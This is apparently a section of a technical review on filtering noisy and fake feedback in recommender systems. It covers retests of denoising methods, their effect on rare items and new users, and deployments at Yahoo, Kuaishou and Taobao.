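On MovieLens, plain training with the new rule had the highest NDCG@20 for all four recommenders. The margins over the best filter were 1% to 4%, and on Recall@20 a filter did better for three of the four. Differences this small may be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues tested DeCA on MovieLens, the NDCG@20 of plain NeuMF had a standard deviation of 0.003 over three runs, about the same as the largest of these margins. Even so, the new rule, which takes almost no extra work, did about as well as the best of six specialised methods.

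The researchers also applied the new rule to the filters themselves, using GMF on MovieLens. It raised NDCG@20 for DCF, from 0.0668 to 0.0736, and slightly for UDT, but lowered it for the other four. Reweighted loss fell from 0.0794 to 0.0759. So reweighted loss beat plain training when both used the old rule and lost to it when both used the new one. Part of its original advantage may have been a luckier stopping point. (Reweighted and truncated loss have identical scores on three of the four measures under the new rule, which could be a copying error, so these two results need some caution.)

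The Yelp results are the best evidence for filtering. DCF improved NDCG@20 by 29% with GMF and 35% with NeuMF, and UDT improved it by 24% with CDAE. The new stopping rule gave plain training nothing close to these gains, and made it slightly worse for three of the four recommenders.

But the filters that did well on Yelp did worse than plain training elsewhere. On MovieLens, DCF scored 9% to 15% below plain training, and UDT scored below it with every recommender. Reweighted loss was the best filter for three recommenders on MovieLens, but with LightGCN on Yelp it scored 30% below plain training. Under the old stopping rule, the six methods beat plain training on NDCG@20 in only 21 of 61 comparisons: 5 of 23 on MovieLens, 6 of 23 on Adressa and 10 of 15 on Yelp. A platform that installed a published filter without testing it would probably have made its recommendations worse.

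### When most clicks count as noise

On Adressa, every method got worse on the test data as training continued. With NeuMF, recall was similar for all of them in the first few passes and then declined, so the final score depended mostly on how early training stopped. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the filters are essentially ineffective at this level of noise.

They also criticise papers that check the validation loss every few hundred steps. Scores fluctuate a lot early in training, and frequent checks give a method more chances to stop on an accidental peak. They recommend checking once per pass.

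Reweighted loss did particularly badly on Adressa. With NeuMF, its Recall@20 was 0.1132, compared with 0.3119 for plain training and the 0.3172 that Wang and colleagues reported for reweighted loss in 2020. The stopping point may explain this. When the researchers trained GMF with reweighted loss, test accuracy fell throughout, but a model trained for 30 passes or more could still score best on the noisy validation data.

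The new rule couldn't do much here, because even if all of the discarded 20% were noise, 51% of the remaining validation data would still be noise. The same arithmetic applies to a filter that drops 20% of the training data.

The noise rate may not be the only cause of the failure. Adressa has only about two clicks per user, so a filter has almost no history to compare a click with. The 2020 experiments also had their smallest gains on Adressa, and Wang and colleagues suggested that high noise and scarce data were both reasons. Adding noise to a denser dataset in steps, up to 60%, would show which matters more.

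### Papers that used cleaner data for tuning

Zeng and colleagues left two methods out of the retest because of how they were originally evaluated. One was BOD, which learns a weight for each interaction while the recommender trains. *Efficient Bi-Level Optimization for Recommendation Denoising* (2022) reports that BOD beat plain training for all four recommenders on all three datasets. According to Zeng and colleagues, the BOD experiments evaluated models directly on the test set. If researchers use test scores to choose when to stop training, the reported score will be too high because it is the best of many attempts. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues described this more cautiously, as a possible leak of test data in BOD's code.

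The BOD paper also states that every denoising method in its experiments beat plain training, but its results show that DeCA lowered LightGCN's Recall@20 on Yelp from 0.0532 to 0.0511.

The other excluded method was AutoDenoise, in which a second neural network sets the weight of each interaction. *Automated Data Denoising for Recommendation* (2023) states that the validation set contains no noisy interactions, and that accuracy on this set is the reward used to train the second network. This design is legitimate for a platform that has some clean data, perhaps from a survey, but it makes comparisons with truncated loss unfair because only AutoDenoise learns from clean examples.

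A survey could also fix the stopping problem more directly. A few thousand answers might be enough to choose between 50 versions of a large recommender, though they are far too few to train one.

### What the labels can bear

In most of these experiments, researchers use the ratings or reading times only to decide which interactions belong in the clean test set. The filters don't use them, so changing the cut-off changes the test set but not the training data.

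The cut-offs for labelling feedback as noise vary a good deal. On MovieLens, the 2025 retest counted ratings below 3 as noise, while the papers that introduced DeCA and DCF counted everything below 5 as noise, including four-star ratings. The retest team's 2026 paper also used the stricter rule. Both of the team's papers credit their MovieLens cut-off to the 2020 experiments by Wang and colleagues, which didn't use MovieLens. On Yelp, a three-star review is clean in the retest but noise in the experiments by He and colleagues, who introduced DCF. Even the 10-second rule gave different results, labelling 247,628 of the same 419,491 Adressa clicks as noise in 2020 and 254,487 in 2025.

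These differences make it hard to say whether the retest contradicts the original papers. The table shows the change in NDCG@20 compared with plain training. The earlier figures for DeCA(p) and truncated loss come from the DeCA paper, and those for DCF come from He and colleagues.

| Filter | Recommender and dataset | Earlier paper | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCA(p) | NeuMF, MovieLens | +27% | −29% |
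| DCF | NeuMF, MovieLens | +13% | −15% |
| Truncated loss | LightGCN, MovieLens | −34% | +6% |
| DCF | NeuMF, Yelp | +6% | +35% |

In the first two rows, which look like failed replications, both results could be right, because a method may be good at finding films that people love and poor at finding films they consider merely acceptable. In the last two rows, filters did better in the retest than before, so the retest wasn't simply harsher on filters.

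Labels can't explain every reversal. In the 2026 paper, DCF did worse than plain GMF on Yelp, with a Recall@50 of 0.0667 against 0.0857, although the team, the dataset and the definition of noise were the same as in 2025. Something else in the set-up must matter a great deal, and until someone identifies it, DCF's earlier gain on Yelp is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

The finding about high noise also depends on which ratings count as noise. Ratings of 3 or below made up 48% of the larger MovieLens dataset in EARD's tests, so the noisy share is probably well over half if fours count too. MovieLens is very noisy by that definition, yet DeCA(p) did well on it in the original paper. This is another reason to suspect that short histories cause much of the trouble on Adressa.

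Testing whether a recommender suggests things people will enjoy is reasonable, but a filter could do well on that test without finding any misclicks, because a low rating usually follows a deliberate choice.

### Retests of fake-profile detectors

For fake profiles, the closest equivalent is the RecAD library, in which Wang and colleagues ran six detectors against five attacks. Detectors that did well or badly on the random attack mostly did the same on the other four. SemiSAD caught no fakes from any of the five attacks, PCA caught at most 6%, and BayesDetector caught 90% or 91% each time.

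Some of this consistency is suspicious. DegreeSAD caught between 62.7% and 63.2% of the fakes in all five tests, although the attacks ranged from using randomly chosen filler items to using neural networks trained to imitate real users. Detection rates would normally vary more. Most of the labelled fakes may have been the same in every test and had little to do with the attack named in the results.

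RecAD gives the detectors a common set-up, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare their results with those in the detectors' original papers. Nobody seems to have published a retest of fake-profile detectors that makes this comparison and also checks how the original researchers chose their cut-offs. PCA would be a good first detector to retest, since its results have varied so much between experiments.

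## Measurements of the genuine feedback that filters destroy

Retests mostly compare average accuracy, but a filter can improve the average while deleting much of the genuine feedback on obscure items or from people with unusual tastes. A rare item has few interactions to learn from, so the model predicts them poorly even when they are sincere. Someone with rare tastes has few similar users, so the model predicts their interactions poorly too. Filters for honest noise tend to treat both kinds of interaction as mistakes, and filters for fake profiles often treat both as signs of an attack.

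*Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar genuine and unwanted feedback look to a trained recommender. It counted MovieLens-1M ratings below 3 as noise and compared the two groups by how well each film matched the tastes the model had learned for the user who rated it. On a scale from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical), the overlap between the groups was 0.98 after training with reweighted loss, 0.97 with truncated loss and 0.83 with the paper's own method.

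If a filter uses only this match, its miss rate and false alarm rate must add up to at least the overlap. With an overlap of 0.83, a filter that catches half of the noise also removes at least 33% of the genuine interactions. With an overlap of 0.98, it removes at least 48%, barely better than the 50% that random deletion would remove. A filter that also uses other information could do better, and real misclicks may be easier to find than low ratings.

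### How filtering shifts training towards popular items

When Zeng and colleagues trained GMF on Yelp, genuine interactions with long-tail items had losses early in training that overlapped with those of noisy interactions and were often higher. Their 2026 paper describes what a filter does in this situation with a head-tail signal ratio:

ratio = (popular-item interactions × their average weight) / (long-tail interactions × their average weight)

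Suppose a log has 800 interactions with popular items and 200 with long-tail items. Plain training gives each interaction a weight of 1, so the ratio of popular to long-tail weight is 4. If a filter gives the popular interactions an average weight of 0.9 and the long-tail ones 0.6, the ratio rises to 720/120, or 6. The long tail's share of the training signal falls from 20% to 14%.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the ratio is higher than under plain training if the filter's weights fall as loss rises and long-tail interactions tend to have higher losses than popular ones. The proof defines the second condition to mean that, for any loss value, a larger share of long-tail interactions than of popular ones exceeds it. A higher average loss isn't enough, because a few extreme losses could produce it.

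A correct filter can also produce a higher ratio. If 90% of the popular interactions and 60% of the long-tail ones were sincere, weights of 0.9 and 0.6 would be correct. Zeng and colleagues think long-tail interactions are probably sincere more often than popular ones, because platforms show popular items more often, which invites accidental clicks, while someone who finds an obscure item probably wanted it. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

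Their remedy, popularity-aware denoising (PAD), adjusts the weight that an existing filter has chosen:

new weight = 1 − s + s × old weight

s = (the item's interactions / the most popular item's interactions)^η

If s is 1, the interaction keeps the filter's weight, and if s is 0, it gets full weight. In the example, setting s to 1 for popular items and 0.5 for long-tail items raises the long-tail weight from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes the ratio 720/160, or 4.5.

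In most of the experiments η was 0.5, so an item with a quarter of the best-seller's interactions has an s of 0.5. An item with 1% of them has an s of 0.1, which raises a weight of 0.6 to 0.96. In a typical catalogue, few items have nearly as many interactions as the best-seller, so PAD probably leaves most items almost unfiltered.

### What happened to coverage and accuracy

Coverage@50 measures how many different items appear in at least one user's top-50 list. If every user had the same list, only 50 items would appear. Zeng and colleagues tracked coverage during training on MovieLens, Amazon-book and Yelp. Models trained with published filters often had lower coverage than models trained without filtering, especially later in training, and spread recommendations less evenly over the catalogue. PAD usually reduced both effects.

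Random lists would also have high coverage, so it is only useful alongside accuracy. The table shows Recall@50, with the lowest and highest scores among six published filters:

| Recommender | Dataset | Plain training | Published filters | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | MovieLens | 0.1998 | 0.1579 to 0.2065 | 0.2085 |
| GMF | Amazon-book | 0.1222 | 0.0874 to 0.1294 | 0.1369 |
| GMF | Yelp | 0.0857 | 0.0667 to 0.0885 | 0.0971 |
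| NeuMF | MovieLens | 0.1974 | 0.1510 to 0.2027 | 0.2081 |
| NeuMF | Amazon-book | 0.1104 | 0.0448 to 0.1192 | 0.1279 |
| NeuMF | Yelp | 0.0728 | 0.0707 to 0.0772 | 0.0802 |
| LightGCN | MovieLens | 0.1938 | 0.1518 to 0.1995 | 0.2018 |
| LightGCN | Amazon-book | 0.1766 | 0.1351 to 0.1731 | 0.1749 |
| LightGCN | Yelp | 0.1215 | 0.0719 to 0.1059 | 0.1140 |

The published filters beat plain training in only 15 of the 54 comparisons. With GMF and NeuMF, PAD did best on every dataset, but with LightGCN, plain training beat every filter on Amazon-book and Yelp. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths sparse data by using information from neighbouring users and items. The choice of recommender mattered more than the filter on Yelp, where plain LightGCN scored 25% higher than GMF with PAD.

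We should be cautious about PAD's gains. Zeng and colleagues used the stopping rule from their 2025 retest. That rule alone improved plain training on MovieLens, and it is unclear from the paper whether the competing methods used it too. PLD's scores also match those of plain training to four decimal places for GMF on Amazon-book and Yelp, and for NeuMF on Yelp, so PLD probably had no effect in those runs.

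Zeng and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their scores are point estimates without statistical tests over repeated runs, and their theorem applies only where long-tail losses are higher. They don't claim that filtering always beats plain training. They also don't report recall separately for long-tail items, which would be the most direct check that PAD preserves useful feedback about those items.

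Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues got opposite results when they tested UDT with LightGCN on Yelp. Li and colleagues found that UDT raised Recall@20 by 17% over plain training, while Zeng and colleagues found that it lowered Recall@50 by 22%. One difference is that Li and colleagues removed low ratings from the validation data, while Zeng and colleagues left them in. This could change which version of each model the researchers kept, but nobody has tested whether it explains the opposite results.

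### Which users lose the most

A single loss threshold removes much more genuine feedback from some users than from others. Suppose one user's genuine clicks have losses of 0.1 to 0.5 and another's have losses of 1.1 to 2. A threshold of 1 deletes all of the second user's genuine clicks but keeps a misclick with a loss of 0.9 from the first user. In experiments for the paper that introduced PLD, Zhang and colleagues found pairs of real users in which one user's genuine clicks had losses similar to those of the noise added to the other's data.

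The amount of genuine feedback at risk depends partly on how the recommender is trained. When LightGCN learned by comparing clicked items with unclicked ones, about 20% of genuine clicks had losses that overlapped with those of the added noise, compared with 12% when it learned from each click separately.

New accounts are also hard to judge. *Are Your Reviewers Being Treated Equally?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied detectors that represent Yelp reviewers, reviews and businesses as a graph and pass information between connected points. Averaging a reviewer's reviews hides occasional spam among normal posts. For example, if one spam review has a suspicion score of 0.9 and nine normal reviews each score 0.1, the average is only 0.18. But a newcomer whose only review scores 0.6 has an average of 0.6, even if the review is sincere.

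Liu and colleagues warn that newcomers therefore face a higher risk of false detection. However, their fairness measure compares how well the detector ranks spam above genuine reviews in each group, and by that measure the detector is more accurate for people with few reviews. Both can be true if the detector finds newcomers' spam easily but also gives their genuine reviews higher spam scores than those of established users. To settle the question, a study would have to count false alarms separately for each group at the threshold a platform uses.

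Some fraud detectors directly use signs that a person is new. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced GraphRfi, which uses the number of products a person has rated and whether their first and last comments share a date. Anyone who has commented only once meets the second condition. The detector also uses many other features, so this alone doesn't make someone a suspect.

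Despite these risks, the least active users sometimes benefit from filtering. Wang and colleagues divided users into four groups by activity and found that truncated and reweighted loss improved GMF's recommendations for every group on Amazon-book and Yelp. But they had already removed the users with the fewest interactions, so the result may not hold for new users.

Li and colleagues found the largest gains among the least active fifth of users on MovieLens-1M. Compared with DAR, the best earlier filter they tested, their method improved Recall@5 by 15.9% for this group and 7.6% for the most active fifth. The overall gain was only 5.6%, so at least one group in between gained less than that. The least active users may have gained so much because a single bad interaction can do more damage in a short history, but MovieLens also leaves out newcomers.

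These studies don't break down false alarms by how unusual a person's taste is, even though unusual taste causes high loss more directly than activity does. They also don't compare social groups, such as those defined by age or language. Liu and colleagues explain that they had no profile information because the reviewers were anonymous. A platform might have this information and could use it to check its own removals.

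### How much the lost volume matters

A filter might do little harm to average accuracy if a recommender has more data than it needs. Researchers trying to make training more efficient have tested this by training on very small subsets. *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (Tran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared random subsets of three large click-prediction datasets with subsets chosen to resemble the full data while avoiding noise.

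The table shows results for DeepFM, a neural network that predicts clicks from features of users and items. AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well the model ranks clicked examples above unclicked ones. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Random 1% | Selected 1% | Random 5% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.7667 | 0.7706 | 0.7790 | 0.8082 |
| Avazu | 0.7145 | 0.7383 | 0.7419 | 0.7852 |
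| KDD | 0.7242 | 0.7443 | 0.7478 | 0.7976 |

Tran and colleagues report that the selected 1% keeps 93% to 95% of full performance. That calculation is generous, because a model that guesses would keep more than 60%. Measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, the selected subsets keep roughly 82% to 88% of the improvement, which is still impressive for so little data.

Deleting 95% of the data at random lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.05, a large loss in a field that treats a difference of 0.001 as significant. But most filters remove far less, and the first few per cent of the data clearly improved accuracy more than later additions did. Losing 5% of a large log at random would therefore probably have little effect on average accuracy.

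The evidence is less reassuring about rare items. DeepFM uses features such as a product's category, so it can learn about an obscure product from similar ones. A collaborative filter learns only from interactions, so losing three of an item's five leaves it little to learn from. Filters for suspect feedback also don't delete at random, and recommendations could get much worse for a small part of the catalogue with little change in AUC over the whole dataset.

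Even a very small dataset can benefit from losing some examples, as long as the filter chooses them well. In tests on the 1% subsets, truncated loss performed poorly, and Tran and colleagues suspect that it discarded too many clicks. Reweighted loss, which keeps every click, did better than ordinary training. But removing the 10% of examples with the highest estimated losses, after allowing for the model's uncertainty, also helped on all three datasets.

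### Ways to remove less genuine feedback

A platform can use looser thresholds for rare items, as PAD does. On MovieLens with GMF, stronger filtering improved NDCG@20 up to a point but reduced coverage. Increasing η then recovered much of the coverage with a smaller effect on accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test PAD against fake accounts, where it seems risky because attackers often promote obscure items. If a filter gives a fake interaction a weight of 0.2 and the target item has 1% of the best-seller's interactions, PAD raises the weight to 0.92. This may remove little protection from filters based on training loss, since coordinated fakes often have low losses and would get through anyway. It would remove much more if a platform applied the same rule to a good fraud detector.

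Reweighting keeps some of the information in every suspect interaction, but the model can still learn from the bad ones. Wang and colleagues observed this when they tracked the losses of bad purchases on Amazon-book. Under truncated loss, these losses became very large, which means the model wasn't learning the purchases. Under reweighted loss, they stayed above those of other interactions but kept falling, which means the model was still learning the bad purchases, though more slowly.

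GraphRfi reweights whole users, reducing each person's influence on the recommender as their estimated probability of fraud rises. The GraphRfi paper argues that detectors inevitably remove some genuine users because they aim to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Under GraphRfi, a genuine user with an estimated 30% fraud probability might keep 70% of their influence, whereas a strict filter would delete them.

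GraphRfi treats large prediction errors, among other features, as evidence of fraud, which could create a feedback loop. The recommender makes large errors for someone with unusual tastes, so that person loses influence. The recommender then learns less about those tastes, and the errors may grow. The other features could stop this loop, but researchers should test what happens to genuine users with unusual tastes.

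Li and colleagues instead limit how much of the model a suspect interaction can use. The model describes each user and item with 32 numbers, and an interaction with a suspicion score of 0.75 can use only eight of them. The score combines training loss with "coherence", which measures how closely the interaction resembles the user's average past interaction. Loss counts for more for users with short histories, because their average is unreliable.

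Using coherence corrects only some of the mistakes of filtering by loss. Among genuine interactions that looked suspicious because of high loss, 19.6% had above-median coherence, compared with the half or so we would expect if the two measures were unrelated. Most of these interactions therefore look odd by both measures, as we would expect if they come from a part of the person's taste that the model hasn't learned.

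The formula also penalises new users. The part of the suspicion score that comes from loss never falls below 0.5, even for a perfect prediction, so a user with almost no history can use only about half of the 32 numbers, however ordinary their behaviour. The method still seemed to protect against low-rated films. It ranked well-rated films above low-rated ones more clearly than DAR did, by 13% to 16% for lists of 10 to 20 films.

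Holding suspect data for review avoids permanent mistakes, but it is much more practical for accounts than for individual clicks or purchases. If a detector flags 90 fake accounts and 198 genuine ones, a team that spends ten minutes on each needs 48 hours. Truncated loss at a 20% drop rate would set aside more than 400,000 purchases from the Amazon-book training data, which is too many to review. A platform could keep suspect accounts out of training until the review is finished, which would protect the recommender for as long as the hold lasts. The delay matters little for books but can make a click on a news story useless. These studies don't measure how accurate such reviews would be.

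A filter can also restore data automatically. He and colleagues separately tested the part of DCF that searches for wrongly dropped interactions, using GMF on MovieLens. It raised Recall@5 from 0.0374 with truncated loss to 0.0435. The complete method reached 0.0471 in this test but only 0.0427 in the paper's main results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They don't report how much noise came back with the restored interactions, but they warn that searching more aggressively increases the risk of making recommendations worse.

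Restoring all the dropped feedback would be a mistake even if most of it is genuine. About nine in ten of the purchases that truncated loss dropped from Amazon-book were genuine, yet recommendations got worse when He and colleagues restored dropped interactions at random. The two results come from different datasets and definitions of noise, but together they suggest that some sincere feedback is so hard to learn from that average accuracy improves without it. The people who gave that feedback may still get worse recommendations when it is left out, so a platform should check accuracy for them separately before excluding it.

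## Filtering on working platforms

Experiments on public datasets compare recommendations with a fixed record of what people did, so they don't measure how people react to the new recommendations. A working platform can measure this with a live test, or A/B test. It splits its traffic at random between its usual model and one trained on filtered data, then compares how people respond. Yahoo ran such tests on its ads, and the results show that finding mistaken clicks is easier than deciding what to do with them.

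### How Yahoo identified accidental clicks

Yahoo shows ads in its mobile apps, and people tap some of them by mistake. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, tried to identify these taps from dwell time, the time between tapping an ad and returning to the app. Ad companies often chose a cutoff by hand, such as five seconds. Tolomei and colleagues estimated one from the data:

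1. Collect the dwell times for each ad with at least 100 clicks, leaving out visits longer than ten minutes.
2. Take logarithms and fit one, two or three overlapping bell curves, adding a curve only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.
3. For ads that need three curves, treat the one with the shortest times as accidental clicks. The other two represent people who meant to click but soon left, and people who stayed.
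4. Find the median of the shortest curve for each ad, then take the median over all ads. Any click with a shorter dwell time counts as accidental.

The researchers used two samples, each with about 10,000 ads and 6.5 million clicks. On the main app, 82.5% of the ads in one sample and 65.4% in the other needed three curves, and the cutoffs were 2.1 and 2.2 seconds. They then used 70 million clicks to set a separate cutoff for each app. The typical cutoff was 2.4 seconds on Android and 1.8 seconds on iPhones and iPads.

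This method is cautious. A median splits a curve in half, so for a typical ad the cutoff misses about half of the clicks that the fitted model treats as accidental. But it should remove few deliberate clicks.

Nobody asked the people who clicked whether they meant to, and Tolomei and colleagues say a reliable set of labels was unachievable. They did check that dwell time reflects a click's value. Across 40 ads, a typical visit lasted about 308 seconds if it led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted, and 26 seconds if it didn't. This shows that long visits are valuable, but not that two-second visits are mistakes.

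Kaplan, Krasne and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, a later study of the same ad system. They compared two ad campaigns in the same position on the same site. One had a 45.5% higher click rate overall, but its rate of clicks lasting under three seconds was only 6.1% higher. If very short clicks showed interest in the ad, the more attractive ad should have received many more of them. Two campaigns are a small sample, but comparing articles in the same way would be a useful check on the ten-second rule that researchers apply to the Adressa news data.

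### One method, two uses

Tolomei and colleagues applied their method to the clicks in both advertisers' bills and the training data. They used the single cutoff from the main app for bills and a separate cutoff for each app for training.

Advertisers who pay per click don't want to pay for mistakes, but charging nothing for them would have cost Yahoo and the apps' publishers too much. The researchers proposed a discount:

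price of an accidental click = normal price × (share of intended clicks on this app / share on the best app)

If 90% of clicks on the best app are intended and 67.5% of those on another app are, an accidental click on the second app costs 75% (67.5/90) of the normal price. On past data, this discount lost about 73% less revenue than charging nothing for accidental clicks.

They deleted the accidental clicks from the data used to train the model that predicts how likely someone is to click an ad. Yahoo uses these predictions to choose which ad to show. In a live test on about 1.8% of the ad traffic in the apps, the model trained without accidental clicks achieved a 3.9% higher click rate and 0.2% more revenue. Both differences were statistically significant.

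Revenue rose much less than clicks. If every ad in the test charged per click, the average price of a click must have fallen by about 3.6%, so the filtered model apparently chose ads that people clicked more often but paid less per click. The researchers don't report how many of the extra clicks were intentional, which would have been the best evidence that the ads suited people better.

### Why Yahoo didn't adopt the filter

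Kaplan and colleagues report that the company never adopted the filtered model because it predicted too few clicks and won fewer auctions in live experiments. They say the earlier results were encouraging only offline, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% live gain that Tolomei and colleagues published. That gain may not have lasted, or later tests may have used different traffic.

The predictions are low because advertisers pay for accidental clicks, which the filtered training data leaves out. Suppose an ad gets 100 clicks in 10,000 views, four of them accidental, and the advertiser pays $1 per click. The ad earns $100. A model trained without the accidental clicks predicts 96 clicks, so the space is valued at $96. If another ad system offers $98, Yahoo's ad loses the space even though it would have earned more. Yahoo would also lose business on sites that refuse ads below a minimum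 expected price.

Many systems combine the predictions of several models or compare them with a fixed threshold, so a missing 4% could change what people see. A recommender that only ranks items against one another wouldn't have this problem if filtering lowered every prediction by the same proportion, but the reduction is uneven because accidental clicks are more common in some places than in others. Yahoo tried removing the accidental clicks and adding a correction for each segment of traffic, but this also performed poorly, probably because the corrections were inaccurate.

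Kaplan and colleagues' solution was to stop treating an accidental click as a sign of interest in a particular ad, but keep it in the total. A small second model estimates the chance of an accidental click from the device, the position on the page and how many ads the person has recently seen. It doesn't use the ad itself. The main model then trains on these labels:

| Event | Usual label | New label |
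|---|---|---|
| Intended click | 1 | 1 |
| Accidental click | 1 | Estimated chance of an accidental click |
| No click | 0 | Estimated chance of an accidental click |

Suppose an ad position gets 1,000 views, ten intended clicks and two accidental ones. The second model learns from the 990 views without an intended click and gives each a label of about 2/990, or 0.002. These labels add up to two, so with the ten intended clicks the total is still 12. The main model learns the right overall click rate without treating the two accidental clicks as evidence of interest in those ads.

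In an 11-day live test in 2021, the new model earned 1.18% more than the production model, which treated all clicks alike. Each model handled 1% of the traffic. Kaplan and colleagues call the difference statistically significant because of the many millions of views, but they don't publish a margin of error and didn't run the old filter alongside the new method. Still, the company rejected two versions of deletion and then earned more by relabelling the same kind of click, which is good evidence that a filter can fail even when it finds the right clicks.

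The share of accidental clicks is less certain than the revenue figure. With a three-second cutoff, 4.17% of all clicks counted as accidental, but the company had recorded dwell times for only 13% of clicks and treated the rest as intentional. About 32% of the clicks with recorded times therefore fell below the cutoff. The true share could be well above 4%, although the clicks with recorded times may not be typical.

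These clicks were more common among new and occasional visitors, making up 6.37% of clicks by people who had seen up to ten ads in the past month and 1.58% of clicks by those who had seen more than 1,000. Kaplan and colleagues think that people who don't know the site well are more likely to tap an ad by accident. If so, deleting a larger share of newcomers' clicks isn't unfair in itself, but a cutoff that is slightly too high would affect newcomers most.

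### Correcting feedback on new videos

Kuaishou, a short-video company, also corrects suspect feedback instead of deleting it. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for new videos, defined as those released within the past 24 hours and viewed fewer than 50,000 times. Users upload tens of millions of videos to Kuaishou every day. The first reactions to a new video influence who sees it next, so a few misleading views can send it to the wrong audience.

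Chen and colleagues argue that feedback on new videos is also noisier. They found 37.7% more new videos in the top tenth of clickbait scores than in the bottom tenth. In a million user sessions, the share of new videos was 28.3% higher in the last three positions than in the first three, and viewers may scroll past the last positions without looking. New videos therefore often appear where feedback could be misleading, but these figures don't measure how many views were actually misleading. Kuaishou could have estimated that with its satisfaction question.

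Filtering by training loss is a particularly poor choice here, because the model predicts almost everyone's reaction to a new video badly. The method instead estimates what the viewer's reaction should have been:

1. Compare the new video's content with that of established videos and find the most similar ones.
2. Predict how much the viewer would like each of these established videos.
3. Average the predictions, giving the closest matches more weight. The result is a substitute label.
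4. Mix the substitute with the label in the log:

corrected label = w × substitute + (1 − w) × recorded label

w = t / (1 + t), where t = training loss × newness

Newness is close to 1 for a video with very few interactions and falls towards 0 as the video gains more. The method keeps t below 1, so the recorded label always counts for more than half.

Suppose the model gives a new video a probability of 0.5 and someone watches it, so the loss is 0.69. If newness is 0.8 and the substitute label is 0.3, then t is 0.55, w is 0.36, and the corrected label is 0.75 instead of 1. Once newness had fallen to 0.01, the corrected label for the same case would be 0.995. Unlike a filter, the method can also raise a recorded 0.

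The substitute can be wrong because it depends on feedback about older videos. If people are also drawn to established clickbait, the model will predict that they like it, and the substitute for a new clickbait video will repeat the mistake. The substitute will also be poor for a new video that appeals to people for a reason its content description leaves out.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error of the substitute label is at most on the order of

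L × (k/N)^(a/d) + σ/√k

k is the number of similar videos used, N is the number of established videos, and d is the number of values that describe each video's content. L and a describe how sharply a viewer's taste can change between similar videos, and σ is the typical size of the random errors in the predictions. Using more similar videos averages out the random errors but brings in poorer matches.

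The proof assumes that predictions for established videos are right on average, so it doesn't cover the clickbait problem. The first term also shrinks extremely slowly when d is large. With 100 numbers per video, halving it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as many established videos, because a is below 1. Real videos probably vary in far fewer than 100 independent ways, but the theorem alone is little reason to trust the method.

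The live test is more persuasive. It ran from 12 to 16 January 2025 on a part of the service with hundreds of millions of daily users. For new videos, these were the changes compared with the existing system:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Views long enough to count as effective | +2.3% |
| Total watch time | +2.9% |
| Long views | +2.7% |
| Short views | −2.0% |
| Likes | +2.9% |
| Comments | +2.4% |
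| New follows | +2.8% |
| Shares | +0.9% |

The combination is encouraging because clickbait might increase views, but we wouldn't expect it to also reduce short views and increase follows. However, the test lasted only five days, and the paper gives no margins of error. It also doesn't report what happened to established videos in the live test, so some of the extra watch time may have come from them. Kuaishou has since deployed the method.

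Offline experiments suggest that the restriction to new items matters. On a small TikTok dataset, the method raised LightGCN's Recall@20 for the least popular items from 0.0011 to 0.0052. When the researchers removed the newness factor, so that the method corrected labels for popular items as readily as for new ones, recall fell to 0.0010.

Recall for more popular items also rose in these experiments, from 0.064 to 0.109 on Amazon sports products, even though the method barely changes their labels. The method uses pictures and text to find similar items, and plain LightGCN doesn't use either. As with the language-model filters, part of the gain may therefore come from this extra information rather than from correcting mistakes.

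### Fake clicks on Taobao

Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, have a strong reason to fake activity. According to Caixin Global's *The Fake Engagement Powering China's Internet* (2019), product searches there often ranked results by the number of items sold. Fake activity can also influence recommendations. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack it calls "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks create a false link between a popular product and a poor one.

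Suppose 60 genuine customers clicked on both a best-selling phone and a good phone case. An attacker then uses 100 accounts to click on the same phone and a poor case. A recommender that counts shared clicks will link the phone more strongly to the poor case and show that case to genuine customers who look at the phone. The attacker doesn't need to imitate those customers' whole histories.

Li and colleagues built a detector for this attack, called RICD, and report that it found fake clicks quickly and effectively in real shopping data. RICD looks for near-bicliques. A biclique is a set of customers and products in which every customer has clicked on every product. Two people who both clicked on a phone and a case are unremarkable, but 50 people who all clicked on the same three best-sellers and one obscure product are suspicious.

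*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later study with Alibaba co-authors, retested this approach against its own detector, GFDN. GFDN is a neural network that combines click patterns with other information about customers and products, and also looks for communities of customers who behave alike. The main dataset held 3.1 million Taobao clicks by 996,090 customers on 381,611 products.

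The labels came from several sources. Taobao's business experts judged some clicks by hand. They also examined dense groups of customers and products, where the researchers labelled clicks as attacks even when the experts weren't completely convinced. The researchers also hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under instruction, so they knew those clicks were fake. Even so, only about 4% of the clicks had labels, and about 15% of the labelled clicks were fake.

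The table shows results on the labelled test clicks. The last column is calculated from the published scores and the number of labels. The minimum-clicks rule repeatedly discards customers and products with too few clicks, then flags every remaining click.

| Detector | Fake clicks caught | Flagged clicks that were fake | Legitimate clicks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICD | 100% | 48% | 19% |
| Minimum-clicks rule | 78% | 84% | 2.6% |
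| GFDN | 98% | 93% | 1.4% |

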